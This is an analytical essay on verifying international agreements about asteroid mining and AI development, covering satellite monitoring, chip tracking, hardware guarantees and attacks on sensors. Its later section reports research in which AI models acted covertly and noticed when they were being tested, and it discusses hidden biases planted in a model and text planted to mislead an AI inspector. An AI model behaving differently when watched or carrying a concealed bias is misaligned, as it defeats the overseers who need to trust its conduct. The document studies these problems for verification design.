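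The studies behind his brief support a narrower claim. Roberts (2021), in *Geosynchronous Satellite Maneuver Classification and Orbital Pattern Anomaly Detection*, trained neural networks to recognise when a satellite starts or stops drifting to a new position, and tested them on every geosynchronous satellite in orbit in 2020. Roberts, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end behavioral mode clustering for geosynchronous satellites*, used an algorithm to distinguish types of engine and styles of manoeuvre without labelled examples. Both methods learn a satellite's usual routine, its "pattern of life", so that departures stand out. A mining fleet would have routines too, but a new fleet would have no history from which to learn them.

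*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) gives accuracy figures from an MIT contest in which teams had to identify changes in satellites' behaviour from 2,402 six-month trajectories, 2,000 of them simulated. The winning team scored 0.95 out of 1 on the public test but 0.81 on the private one, where about three-quarters of the trajectories were real. The measure, F2, combines the share of real events a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. Prothmann and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the shift from clean simulations to noisy real data.

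Satellites that sneak up on other satellites are a harder problem. Kwon and Yoon (2026) point out in *PairWatch* that a detector that examines one satellite at a time can miss such an approach, because the target may do nothing unusual. In their test, a standard single-satellite method ranked a real approach above an innocent case only 23% of the time, which is worse than chance. Their own model examines how two satellites move relative to each other and detects an approach followed by a withdrawal. It gave all 11 real approaches in the test, made by Russian inspection satellites, higher scores than any of the 82 routine cases. Without retraining, it also gave a high score to a Chinese satellite's 2022 approach to a defunct navigation satellite.

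Kwon and Yoon argue that this result is not due to chance in a small sample, because the model separated the two groups in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. But if the lowest real score is above the highest routine one, every resampling has to separate them, since drawing again from the same scores cannot reverse their order. Zero false alarms in 82 cases is still compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of 3 or 4%. When the comparison was a pair of German radar satellites that fly in close formation for scientific research, the model ranked the real approach higher only about 60% of the time.

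When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections. If a system checked each of the 15,800 working satellites once a fortnight and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would face about 158 false alarms every fortnight, and a single genuine approach would make up less than 1% of the alerts. One of the rival detectors that Kwon and Yoon tested would have been much worse, with roughly one false alarm for every five routine manoeuvres.

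Combining sensors is one way to reduce false alarms. If a second sensor had the same error rate but its errors were independent of the first's, and analysts acted only when both raised an alarm, the 158 false alarms would fall to about two. But analysts would also miss more real violations. If each sensor detects 80% of violations, both will detect the same violation only 64% of the time. AI can reduce this trade-off by weighing partial evidence from many sources, such as a faint heat source, a missing radio signal and an unexplained course change, none of which would justify an alarm alone.

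AI could also process data on board the satellite. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force to Issue Cislunar RFIs for Commercial Tech, AI* reports that AFRL plans to do this on Oracle-P, its second cislunar satellite, to reduce the volume of images it sends to Earth, and that the Space Force wants software that lets distant craft handle faults and adjust their own missions. Onboard processing would matter more in the asteroid belt, where a signal's round trip can take half an hour or more. But Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists limited energy and radiation among the obstacles. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025), in *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, judged that the most capable processors did not yet tolerate radiation well enough to work reliably in space.

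A shortage of examples is probably a bigger obstacle for monitoring mines. Lavezzi, Siew and colleagues report that small training sets commonly limit even the classification of ordinary space objects. There are no real examples of illegal asteroid mines, so developers would have to simulate them, and a model can learn to recognise the simulator instead of the activity. One detector in the *PairWatch* tests did this. It had the best overall score of any model, almost entirely because it could tell one kind of simulated data from another, but it was the worst of the neural networks at picking out real approaches.

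A violator would also try to mislead the system. Roberts recalls that the United States described its first CORONA spy satellites as scientific missions, and that in 2013 US officials disputed China's claim that a launch was for research when its path resembled an anti-satellite weapon test. An experienced analyst might see through such stories, but software that reads public documents may repeat them. A mine's owner could publish plausible research plans, run the machinery only when the asteroid was behind the Sun as seen from Earth, or set up decoys to use up the inspectors' time. Attacks on the sensors are a separate problem.

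### Research or mining?

An orbiter's photographs can't always show whether a machine on an asteroid is doing research or prospecting. A scientist studying the asteroid's history might drill a core, heat the rock and collect the water that comes out, and so might a company testing whether the site was worth mining. In 2020 NASA agreed to pay one company a dollar for lunar soil that the company would scoop up and leave where it was. The sale changed who owned the soil, but no camera could have distinguished that scoop from a scientific one.

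The quantity of material mined is a better guide than the purpose of the mining, because inspectors can measure tonnes instead of guessing at motives. The six Apollo landings brought back 382 kg of rock and soil altogether, so a treaty could allow each party several tonnes a year without hindering science. However, such a limit would give people a reason to work just below it at many sites at once. It would also do little about a small machine that copies itself, because the danger comes from what it will grow into.

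Declarations would make the problem much easier, because inspectors could compare what a party does with what it said it would do. States already make similar declarations for geosynchronous orbit, where they file their satellites' positions with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. *Measuring Compliance to the International Telecommunication Union's Geosynchronous Orbital Assignments* (Roberts, 2024) used an algorithm to compare those filings with public tracking data for nearly 1,000 satellites. More than 20% of satellites were out of compliance at any given time in recent years, and another 15% were outside their assigned positions but in parts of the orbit that nobody else was using. Government satellites were out of compliance more often than commercial ones. Tracking data alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't include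 satellites' assigned positions.

A duty to declare would also make it possible to find a violation without proving intent. If every drill, reactor and large solar collector beyond Earth orbit had to be registered, an unregistered one would be a breach whatever its purpose. The rule would not catch a plant that its owner registered as a laboratory but used as a mine.

The parties would need baselines and visits for that. A baseline is a survey of the site's shape, heat and surface before work starts. Digging out 30,000 tonnes of rock would leave a hole of about 15,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube 25 metres on a side. The hole would be 0.003% of the volume of a kilometre-sized asteroid and undetectable from Earth, but an orbiter with a good earlier map could measure it easily. A baseline would also expose the gigawatt plant that looks like a larger, darker asteroid.

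Visitors could go further and check the power supply, waste rock and storage tanks. Under the 1967 treaty, though, the host would have time to hide evidence before they arrived. Permanent instruments could monitor the site between visits, like the sealed cameras nuclear inspectors leave in plants. A robot could do most of this work, but the parties would have to agree on who built it and what it was allowed to inspect, since a mine's owner could reasonably fear that an inspector would copy its technology.

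### Who owns the evidence

A finding will persuade a rival only if the rival trusts the data behind it. The best-known public catalogue of space objects belongs to the US Space Force. Roberts notes that it leaves out some classified American satellites, records Chinese and Russian objects more often than others, and does not publish the uncertainty of its measurements. An AI system trained on it could learn to treat American secrecy as normal and Chinese manoeuvres as suspicious. China would have good reason to reject such a system's findings, and could not rely on it to check the United States. Roberts recommends more complete catalogues, including civilian ones, and open access to the code and training sources of any AI that regulators use.

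In 1978, at the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament, France proposed a more ambitious solution, an International Satellite Monitoring Agency that would verify arms agreements and watch crises on behalf of all states. A group of UN experts judged it technically feasible and suggested building it in stages. It would first analyse pictures from other countries' satellites, then acquire its own ground stations, and finally operate its own satellites. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union supported the plan, and the agency was never created. Both countries already had spy satellites and would have given up an advantage by sharing what they could see.

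In the 1980s, Canada's PAXSAT project studied whether countries without spy satellites could do the monitoring themselves. PAXSAT A would have inspected other satellites in orbit for weapons, while PAXSAT B would have monitored forces on the ground. The studies concluded that civilian technology available to countries other than the superpowers would be good enough, and that inspectors could infer much about a satellite's function from its visible design. Canada did not build either system.

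The first stage of the French plan would be easier now, because a joint centre could buy commercial images and tracking data. It would be harder to repeat beyond the Moon, where almost no commercial sensors operate and a few governments would have to supply nearly all the data. As a compromise, each party could run its own sensors and send the raw data to the joint centre as it arrived, so that nobody could quietly delete an inconvenient observation later. But raw data also reveals how good a sensor is and what it cannot detect, which is the information a state planning to cheat would most want.

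## Inspecting AI systems and the computers they run on

Even perfect surveillance of the asteroids would miss AI development on Earth, which will probably determine who gains a decisive strategic advantage. The parties would also have to inspect any AI system they let judge disputes or punish violations, since each would suspect the other of tampering with it.

Verifying limits on AI development is a bigger job than checking a shared adjudicator, because inspectors have to account for nearly every large group of AI chips in the world, including any that a government is hiding. To check an adjudicator, they can examine one system in a building the parties designed together, although they then have to predict how it will behave.

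In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey ways the United States and China could check each other's AI work. The paper comes from MIRI, an institute that opposes building superintelligence any time soon. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They think states could eventually build all six layers, each able to verify compliance by itself. But they also think violators will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

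### Finding the chips

Inspectors can count chips more easily than programs because few factories make chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to a United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, visit the data centre that bought it, and set up cameras to check that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could start immediately if governments allowed them. They recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect, especially as it becomes possible to train one model across several distant sites.

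Public information gives an incomplete picture of the world's AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogues more than 500 systems from public data and estimates that they make up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

A chip could also report its location. Servers at known places would send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside, and the method works only if nobody can extract that key.

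Chips that companies have already sold are a harder problem. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can audit. The project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text. Most of these chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant supplies. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

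Customer records may be less helpful than this suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that *AI 2040* expects to remain untraced. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, a Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites, and nobody has proved in court where the rest went.

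The comparison isn't exact, because the smugglers were evading American export controls and there were no international inspectors in China to look for the chips. A Chinese government that wanted an agreement could help inspectors find them, but inspections are needed in case it doesn't.

Inspectors could trace nearly all of the world's chips and still miss a large share of China's. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total, which implies that China has roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power. If inspectors traced 98.5% of the world's chips and all the missing ones were in China, China would be hiding about a sixth of its own. Astral Codex Ten interprets the estimate to mean that the United States could be sure of auditing 98.5% of *China's* chips, which is a much stronger claim.

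According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objects that researchers may discover a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The plan tries to slow such discoveries, but counting chips would not prevent them. Another commenter is less worried, because chips wear out after about five years and spies would probably find the project. Both sides are guessing, with little data, about how AI will progress and how well governments keep secrets.

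In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Friedman makes the more basic objection that the parties would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. Supporters call the scheme "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman is right that some trust remains, though the designs below try to reduce how much each party needs.

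### Working out what the chips are doing

Chips draw more power when they work harder, so inspectors can use a power meter to estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare it with what the owner has declared. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 2% error in the estimate could conceal the work of 2,000 chips, and the same error at ten such sites could conceal the work of 20,000.

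Power readings reveal less about what kind of work the chips are doing, and Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult to identify from power alone if a state were trying to mislead inspectors. Network traffic is more informative, because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange data. Inspectors could attach devices to record this traffic and check whether it fits the declared job.

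Another option is to limit network traffic instead of analysing it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

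To prove that a particular job ran, the owner could keep a log and regular snapshots of the model during training. Verifiers would re-run randomly chosen stretches and check that the results match. If the owner had falsified 5% of the stretches, re-running 60 randomly chosen stretches would give about a 95% chance of including a false one. But the verifiers need a computer that both sides trust, and they have to allow for small differences that rounding can cause in honest re-runs. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to test for code and data designed to fool such checks.

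Employees may know things that no instrument measures, such as that their employer keeps a second set of records. States could interview them or set up whistleblower programmes without much new technology. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests a dissent channel for staff of a hypothetical US government AI project, with a surrogate speaking for them to keep them anonymous. She also suggests protecting anyone who discloses information in the reasonable belief that this would make a catastrophe less likely. Whistleblowing under an international agreement would be harder for both staff and governments, because employees would be helping a rival country investigate their own.

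The table summarises the six layers of Baker and colleagues, with some additions to the last column.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside the chip | Work that does not match the declaration | Work on older chips, or on chips with a hidden flaw |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Work at sites without taps |
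| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs | More computing than the declared jobs need | Violations within the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, false records, orders to cheat | Small projects with loyal staff |
| Interviews | Staff accounts that contradict each other | Good liars, and people who know little |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and purchases | Well-kept secrets, and evidence too sensitive to show others |

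If each of the six layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation and the layers are independent, at least one will catch it about 98% of the time. That falls to 75% if the three technical layers always succeed or fail together, and the three that depend on people do too. A government that can keep its staff quiet will weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, although Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent".

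The AI transition would also weaken these two layers, which depend on AI development involving many people. Once AI systems do most of the research, a secret project may need only a few trusted staff. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements, which could partly replace the conscience of human staff. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

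### A guarantee beside every chip

A *hardware-enabled guarantee* is a tamper-resistant mechanism in or beside a chip that proves or limits what the chip computes. The most ambitious version, the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee* (flexHEG), is a proposed technology (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Some AI chips already have simpler security features. For example, Nvidia's "Confidential Computing" can run approved code while hiding the data from whoever operates the machine. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

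A flexHEG would put a second, much smaller processor next to the AI chip and enclose both securely. This *guarantee processor* would monitor the AI chip, for instance by saving snapshots of its memory, and check whether its activity matched the declared job. It would then sign a statement of the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the statement came from that processor and that nobody had altered it. For example, the statement could say that the chip spent March running an approved model, without revealing what the model was working on.

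It could also enforce promises about the chip's future use, because it would control the chip. It could stop the chip from connecting to unapproved chips, running a training job above an agreed size, or working after its licence expired. The same control could be used to punish a violator. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that *AI 2040* would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time.

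If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would detect the attempt and the device would disable itself, perhaps destroying the chip. The owner could claim this was an accident, but it would no longer have a working chip to cheat with, and inspectors would see that the signed reports had stopped. If an attack succeeded, the device would keep sending reports, but they would be false, so inspectors would also have to test devices and examine them for damage.

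China might not trust a guarantee processor designed in America, so Aarne and Petrie recommend an open design, in which engineers from rival countries justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each device could contain one processor from each bloc and lock itself whenever their outputs differed. It could also have two enclosures, one inside the other. Both countries would then have to collude to fake a report. But either country could also stop the device, through malice or a fault, which would be a serious drawback in a system that has to keep working during a crisis.

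The parties would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices. If a manufacturer had secretly altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them. With 10,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99.99%. Random checks are therefore good at preventing a large secret training run. They are poor at preventing theft, because a single altered device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and the chance of examining that device would be 0.1%.

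Most of this verification technology does not exist yet. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend that the US government accelerate work on it. Friedman reports that AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Inspection can make the inspected state easier to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and often no level of monitoring does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where searches for forbidden weapons could also help the United States find targets.

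The trade-off may be worse for AI. An inspector can examine a missile without being able to take it, but an AI model is a file, and an inspector who copies its *weights*, the numbers set during training, has the whole model. Even without the weights, a rival may learn from a thorough inspection how to attack the data centre or mislead the AI. The risk also grows during the AI transition, because the leader's models become more valuable when the other side most needs to inspect them.

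Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. An inspector needs to know that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the measurements that would prove it could reveal how to build one. An *information barrier* puts the measuring instrument inside a sealed box that shows only a green or a red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, but never used them in an agreement. The box might leak the host's secrets or mislead the inspector by showing green for a fake. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose some to use and others to take apart.

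*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its design. A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this method, neutrons pass through the warhead and leave bubbles in detectors behind it. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 300 bubbles in a certain detector. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 beforehand, to bring the total to 1,000, and prepares every other detector to reach the same total. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in every detector and learns nothing about the design. A fake that let through more neutrons might bring the total in that detector to 1,100.

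The host could cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead and decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object. Each round then has a 50% chance of exposing the fraud by pairing the doctored set with the reference warhead. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is about 97%. In 2016, researchers demonstrated the physics on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. The method shows only that two objects match, so the inspector still needs a reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

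An AI inspector could play a similar role for AI. The parties would load it into a sealed computer with the rival's model, code and records, let it examine everything, release only its verdict, and then erase the inspector. Scher and Thiergart think such a system could verify complex properties without revealing secrets, if AI develops in ways that make it trustworthy. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so 1,000 verdicts carry at most 125 bytes, far too little to copy the weights of a large model, which can fill a terabyte. Verdicts could still reveal important facts, such as whether a military system has a certain ability, so the parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

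The verdict is only as reliable as the AI inspector, though. Whoever trained it might have taught it to overlook certain violations, and the material it examined might include text meant to mislead it. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches a judgement, whereas a warhead detector measures a simple physical quantity that both sides understand. Using inspectors from several developers would help only if the inspectors did not share weaknesses.

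A verdict without evidence is also hard to contest, and even an accurate inspector will sometimes raise a false alarm. A wrongly accused state could clear itself only by revealing what the sealed computer was meant to protect. A better system might begin with a verdict and then disclose evidence in stages to people both sides had approved. This would reduce the trade-off between transparency and security but not remove it, because the most serious disputes would require the most disclosure.

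### The right model and the right behaviour

If the parties agree on an AI model to act as their adjudicator or enforcer, they need to know that it is the model actually running and that it will act as they agreed.

Computer scientists largely know how to check that the model running is the one the parties approved. A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and altering even one of the model's weights would change it. The parties could record the fingerprint when they approve the model, and a guarantee processor could sign the fingerprint of whatever is running. The fingerprint would also have to cover the surrounding software, because the same model can behave very differently with other instructions or tools. If the hardware is secure, a match is very strong evidence that nobody has swapped the model.

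Like the warhead test, the match only compares an object with a reference, so it doesn't show whether the model was trustworthy in the first place. The parties have to test the model to learn how it behaves, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages.

Inspection is difficult partly because models can notice when someone is testing them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI models not to act covertly against their instructions. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes the situation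 is real. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, also found that such remarks became more common during an OpenAI training run.

A foreign inspector would probably find such awareness harder to notice. The researchers could read the models' written reasoning, but a developer might refuse to show it to a rival state.

Tests can't prove that a model will always behave well. If it behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that estimate assumes that the tests resemble the situations the model will face. An enforcer's most important decision would come when one party was about to take over the solar system. That has never happened, and testers would struggle to simulate it convincingly. A developer could also have trained the model to favour the developer's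 own country in some rare circumstance, and testers who didn't know the circumstance would have little chance of discovering the bias.

More testing helps, and methods that examine a model's internal workings instead of its behaviour might too. But for now, the parties could hope for much stronger proof of which model is running than of what it will do. They would be safer giving it narrow tasks whose results people can check, such as matching satellite images with declarations, than giving it control of a fleet of weapons. Rivals also might not accept its rulings as fair.

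### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to move AI computing into space, where sunlight is nearly constant. In January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027.

Some inspections would be easier in space. A group of 10,000 H100 chips with their supporting equipment needs around 13 MW, which at 30% efficiency requires about 31,000 square metres of solar panels, more than four football pitches. It also needs radiators perhaps half that size. Inspectors could use other satellites to photograph both and estimate the most computing the group could do. Every chip sent from Earth would also have to pass through a launch site, where inspectors could count it and check its guarantee processor. After launch, the owner could physically reach the chip only by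 sending another spacecraft, whose approach might be visible.

Nearly everything else would be harder. Inspectors could not visit to replace a broken meter, bring back a random sample of chips, or fit new devices to satellites already in orbit, and there would be no staff on board to interview. The Outer Space Treaty also gives no right to visit a satellite in orbit. Satellites can exchange data by narrow laser beams that outsiders can't easily intercept, so inspectors could not tell from camera images whether a thousand satellites were answering customers' questions separately or training one model together. They would need taps installed on board before launch, or agreed limits on the speed of the laser links.

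The parties would therefore have to agree on the inspection rules before the satellites launched. Even then, the system would cover only chips from known factories. If robotic factories on the Moon or an asteroid started making chips, inspectors would have to find those factories before they could count the chips.

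## Attacks on the satellites and sensors that do the watching

A state that cannot hide a mine or a data centre from inspectors can try to disable the inspectors' instruments. An *anti-satellite weapon* is any means of destroying, disabling, blinding or taking over a satellite, so it can be malware as well as a missile. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing such weapons. The United States, Russia and China have the most significant arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). These three states are therefore the best able to attack a monitoring system, and they are also the ones a space agreement would most need to restrain.

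### Ways to stop a satellite

The ratings in this table are rough judgements and apply to satellites near Earth.

| Method | Can the victim recover? | Can others identify the attacker? | Cost to the attacker | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile or deliberate collision | No | Usually, because a missile launch is visible | High | Debris, sometimes for decades |
| Nuclear detonation in orbit | No | Probably | Very high | Radiation harms every country's satellites |
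| Laser | Yes after dazzling, no after blinding | With difficulty | High to build, low to use | Few |
| Jamming | Yes, once it stops | Often, by locating the transmitter | Low | May disrupt other users |
| Cyber intrusion | Often, after repairs | Slowly and with doubt | Low | May spread to unrelated customers |
| Close approach and seizure | Rarely | Yes, but its purpose may be unclear | High | Few, unless the craft collide |
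| Attack on a ground station | Yes, if there are spares | Easily for a bomb, less so for sabotage | Low to moderate | Possible deaths, and a wider war |

The target's altitude mainly determines how long debris from a missile strike stays in orbit. On 11 January 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites about 860 km up and created more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. India hit a target below 300 km on 27 March 2019, and the tracked fragments burned up within a few years. Russia's test on 15 November 2021, a little under 500 km up, produced more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

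Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests. Of these, 2,773 are still in orbit, compared with 2,920 in its *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025). Debris should deter states that need the same orbits for their own satellites. Debris would deter a dominant actor less if most of that actor's industry were on asteroids and it could quickly replace its losses near Earth.

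A nuclear detonation would be even less selective. Radiation from an American test 400 km up in July 1962 disabled several satellites, including Britain's first. *A New Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a 2025 US intelligence report that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites. Russia has denied this. Placing a nuclear weapon in orbit would violate Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty.

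In war, combatants have so far used only non-destructive methods against satellites. The United States took satellite jammers to its recent operations in Venezuela and Iran, and one crew member had 72 hours to pack the equipment and leave for Iran (The Vanguard USA's *Space Force shows WSJ jammers used in Venezuela, Iran ops*). The newest American jammer fits in a shipping container. But Stone (2026) argues in *You cannot jam your way to space superiority* that a victim of jamming can often adapt by changing frequency or using other sensors.

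Lasers can damage sensors as well as dazzle them. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that China already has several ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit. The agency also forecasts that China might put such weapons in space by the late 2020s, according to The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons*. Both assessments come from the military intelligence service of China's main rival.

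Cyberattacks can disable a satellite network without damaging its satellites. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management system of Viasat's KA-SAT network and disabled tens of thousands of customers' modems across Europe. The satellite was unharmed, but about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote connection. The European Union, Britain and the United States did not publicly blame Russia until 10 May. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports 161 cyber operations by both sides against the space sector during the war up to March 2025.

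China has also shown that one satellite can seize another, although the only known target was defunct. In January 2022, its Shijian-21 towed a dead BeiDou navigation satellite to a graveyard orbit, according to GSMinfo's *Китай може розмістити лазерну зброю в космосі до 2030 року*, which cites the DIA report. *PairWatch* flagged this approach in the tests described earlier. China presented the mission as a test of satellite servicing and debris removal, which it may well have been. In the second half of 2025, Shijian-21 docked repeatedly with Shijian-25 and probably took on fuel. Refuelling in orbit would let one tug visit many satellites. American satellites have also made close approaches to Chinese ones, according to Samson and Brett.

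The time a violator must keep a sensor out of action depends on what it wants to hide. An industrial plant that doubles every month grows only about 2% in a day, so a day of jamming would conceal almost nothing, and inspectors would see the plant once the jamming stopped. But a spacecraft that changed its velocity by 1 km per second when the jamming began could be 86,000 km from where inspectors expected it a day later. Brief attacks would therefore be more useful for covering a sudden move, such as an assault on the enforcer, than for hiding a mining operation.

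### When a captured sensor keeps reporting

An attacker who captures a sensor can choose what it reports and keep the reports plausible, so its users may not notice. Jamming or destroying the sensor is easier to detect because the reports stop.

The violator might control the sensor's owner. Private companies already decide who can use important satellite services. When Russian troops were using SpaceX's Starlink network in Ukraine, the Ukrainian government had to work with the company to cut off their access. A government that can give such a company orders could tell it to leave an asteroid out of its reports.

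An intruder could instead alter the software so that the sensor reported accurately on everything except one site, or replace the data on its way to the inspectors. Secure World Foundation's 2026 report describes communications satellites in geosynchronous orbit that do not encrypt their data, and major breaches of the European Space Agency's computers. During protests in January 2026, Iran briefly cut people off from the internet by sending false signals to their Starlink terminals.

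*Signed data* would make tampering in transit detectable. Each sensor would hold a secret key, like the guarantee processor in the last section, and use it to sign every image along with the time and a fingerprint of the previous image. Changing an image would invalidate its signature, and deleting one would break the chain of fingerprints. But the signature would still be valid if the camera's software erased a mine from the image before signing it, if somebody signed a fake image with a stolen key, or if the camera photographed a decoy.

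Surprise tests would help a little. One party could switch on lamps at a remote site in a secret pattern, then request an image of the site from the sensor. Old or invented images would not show the right pattern. But a careful forger would pass the test by sending real images of the test site and faking only those of the mine.

The better protection is to have several independently owned sensors watch the same place. If two sensors give conflicting readings, the parties know that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. With three, a majority vote still works if one sensor is captured, and tolerating *f* captured sensors takes at least 2*f* + 1 in total. Suppose five owners each point a sensor at the same asteroid, and a violator has a 10% chance of capturing each one. If these chances are independent, the violator will capture a majority less than 1% of the time. If all five sensors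 also run the same control software, and the violator has a 5% chance of taking over that software, the chance of capturing a majority rises to almost 6%.

Five sensors for each suspicious asteroid would be expensive, and honestly operated sensors will sometimes disagree because one has a worse view. Their owners can also be less independent than they look, since a dominant actor could buy the companies or threaten the governments behind the sensors. Cryptography cannot detect that a legitimate owner is following that actor's orders. Cross-checking then works only if at least one owner is beyond the actor's control or is willing to contradict it in public.

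### The promise not to interfere

In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites and other remote sensors. Under Article XII, each party would use its own sensors, known in diplomacy as *national technical means*, to check the other's compliance, and neither would use deliberate concealment to impede them. Article XIII created a joint commission whose tasks included discussing "unintended interference".

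No treaty defined national technical means. Writing for the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government, Gleason and Riesbeck (2020) explain that a definition would have exposed secret capabilities and shown cheats which sensors to avoid. The vagueness was also useful because it led the two countries, in practice, to extend the ban to nearly all of each other's military and intelligence satellites.

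Later treaties repeated the promise, including SALT II, START I, New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but each promise lasted only as long as its treaty. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty and withdrew six months later, as Article XV allowed (Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*). New START expired on 5 February 2026, which ended its non-interference clause. The day before, Russia's foreign ministry had declared that neither party had any further obligations under the treaty, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

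The same ban on interference may survive in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which renews itself every five years unless a party gives notice. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, so a new term should have begun in December 2025. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the treaty as current, but its status today is uncertain. Even if the ban still applies, it protects only the means of checking compliance with a 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests.

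The remaining protection, Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, is much vaguer. It requires states to act with "due regard" for each other's interests in space and to consult before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference. Many scholars think that deliberately interfering with another country's satellite would breach this duty, but Gleason and Riesbeck point out that the treaty defines no procedure for settling such a dispute.

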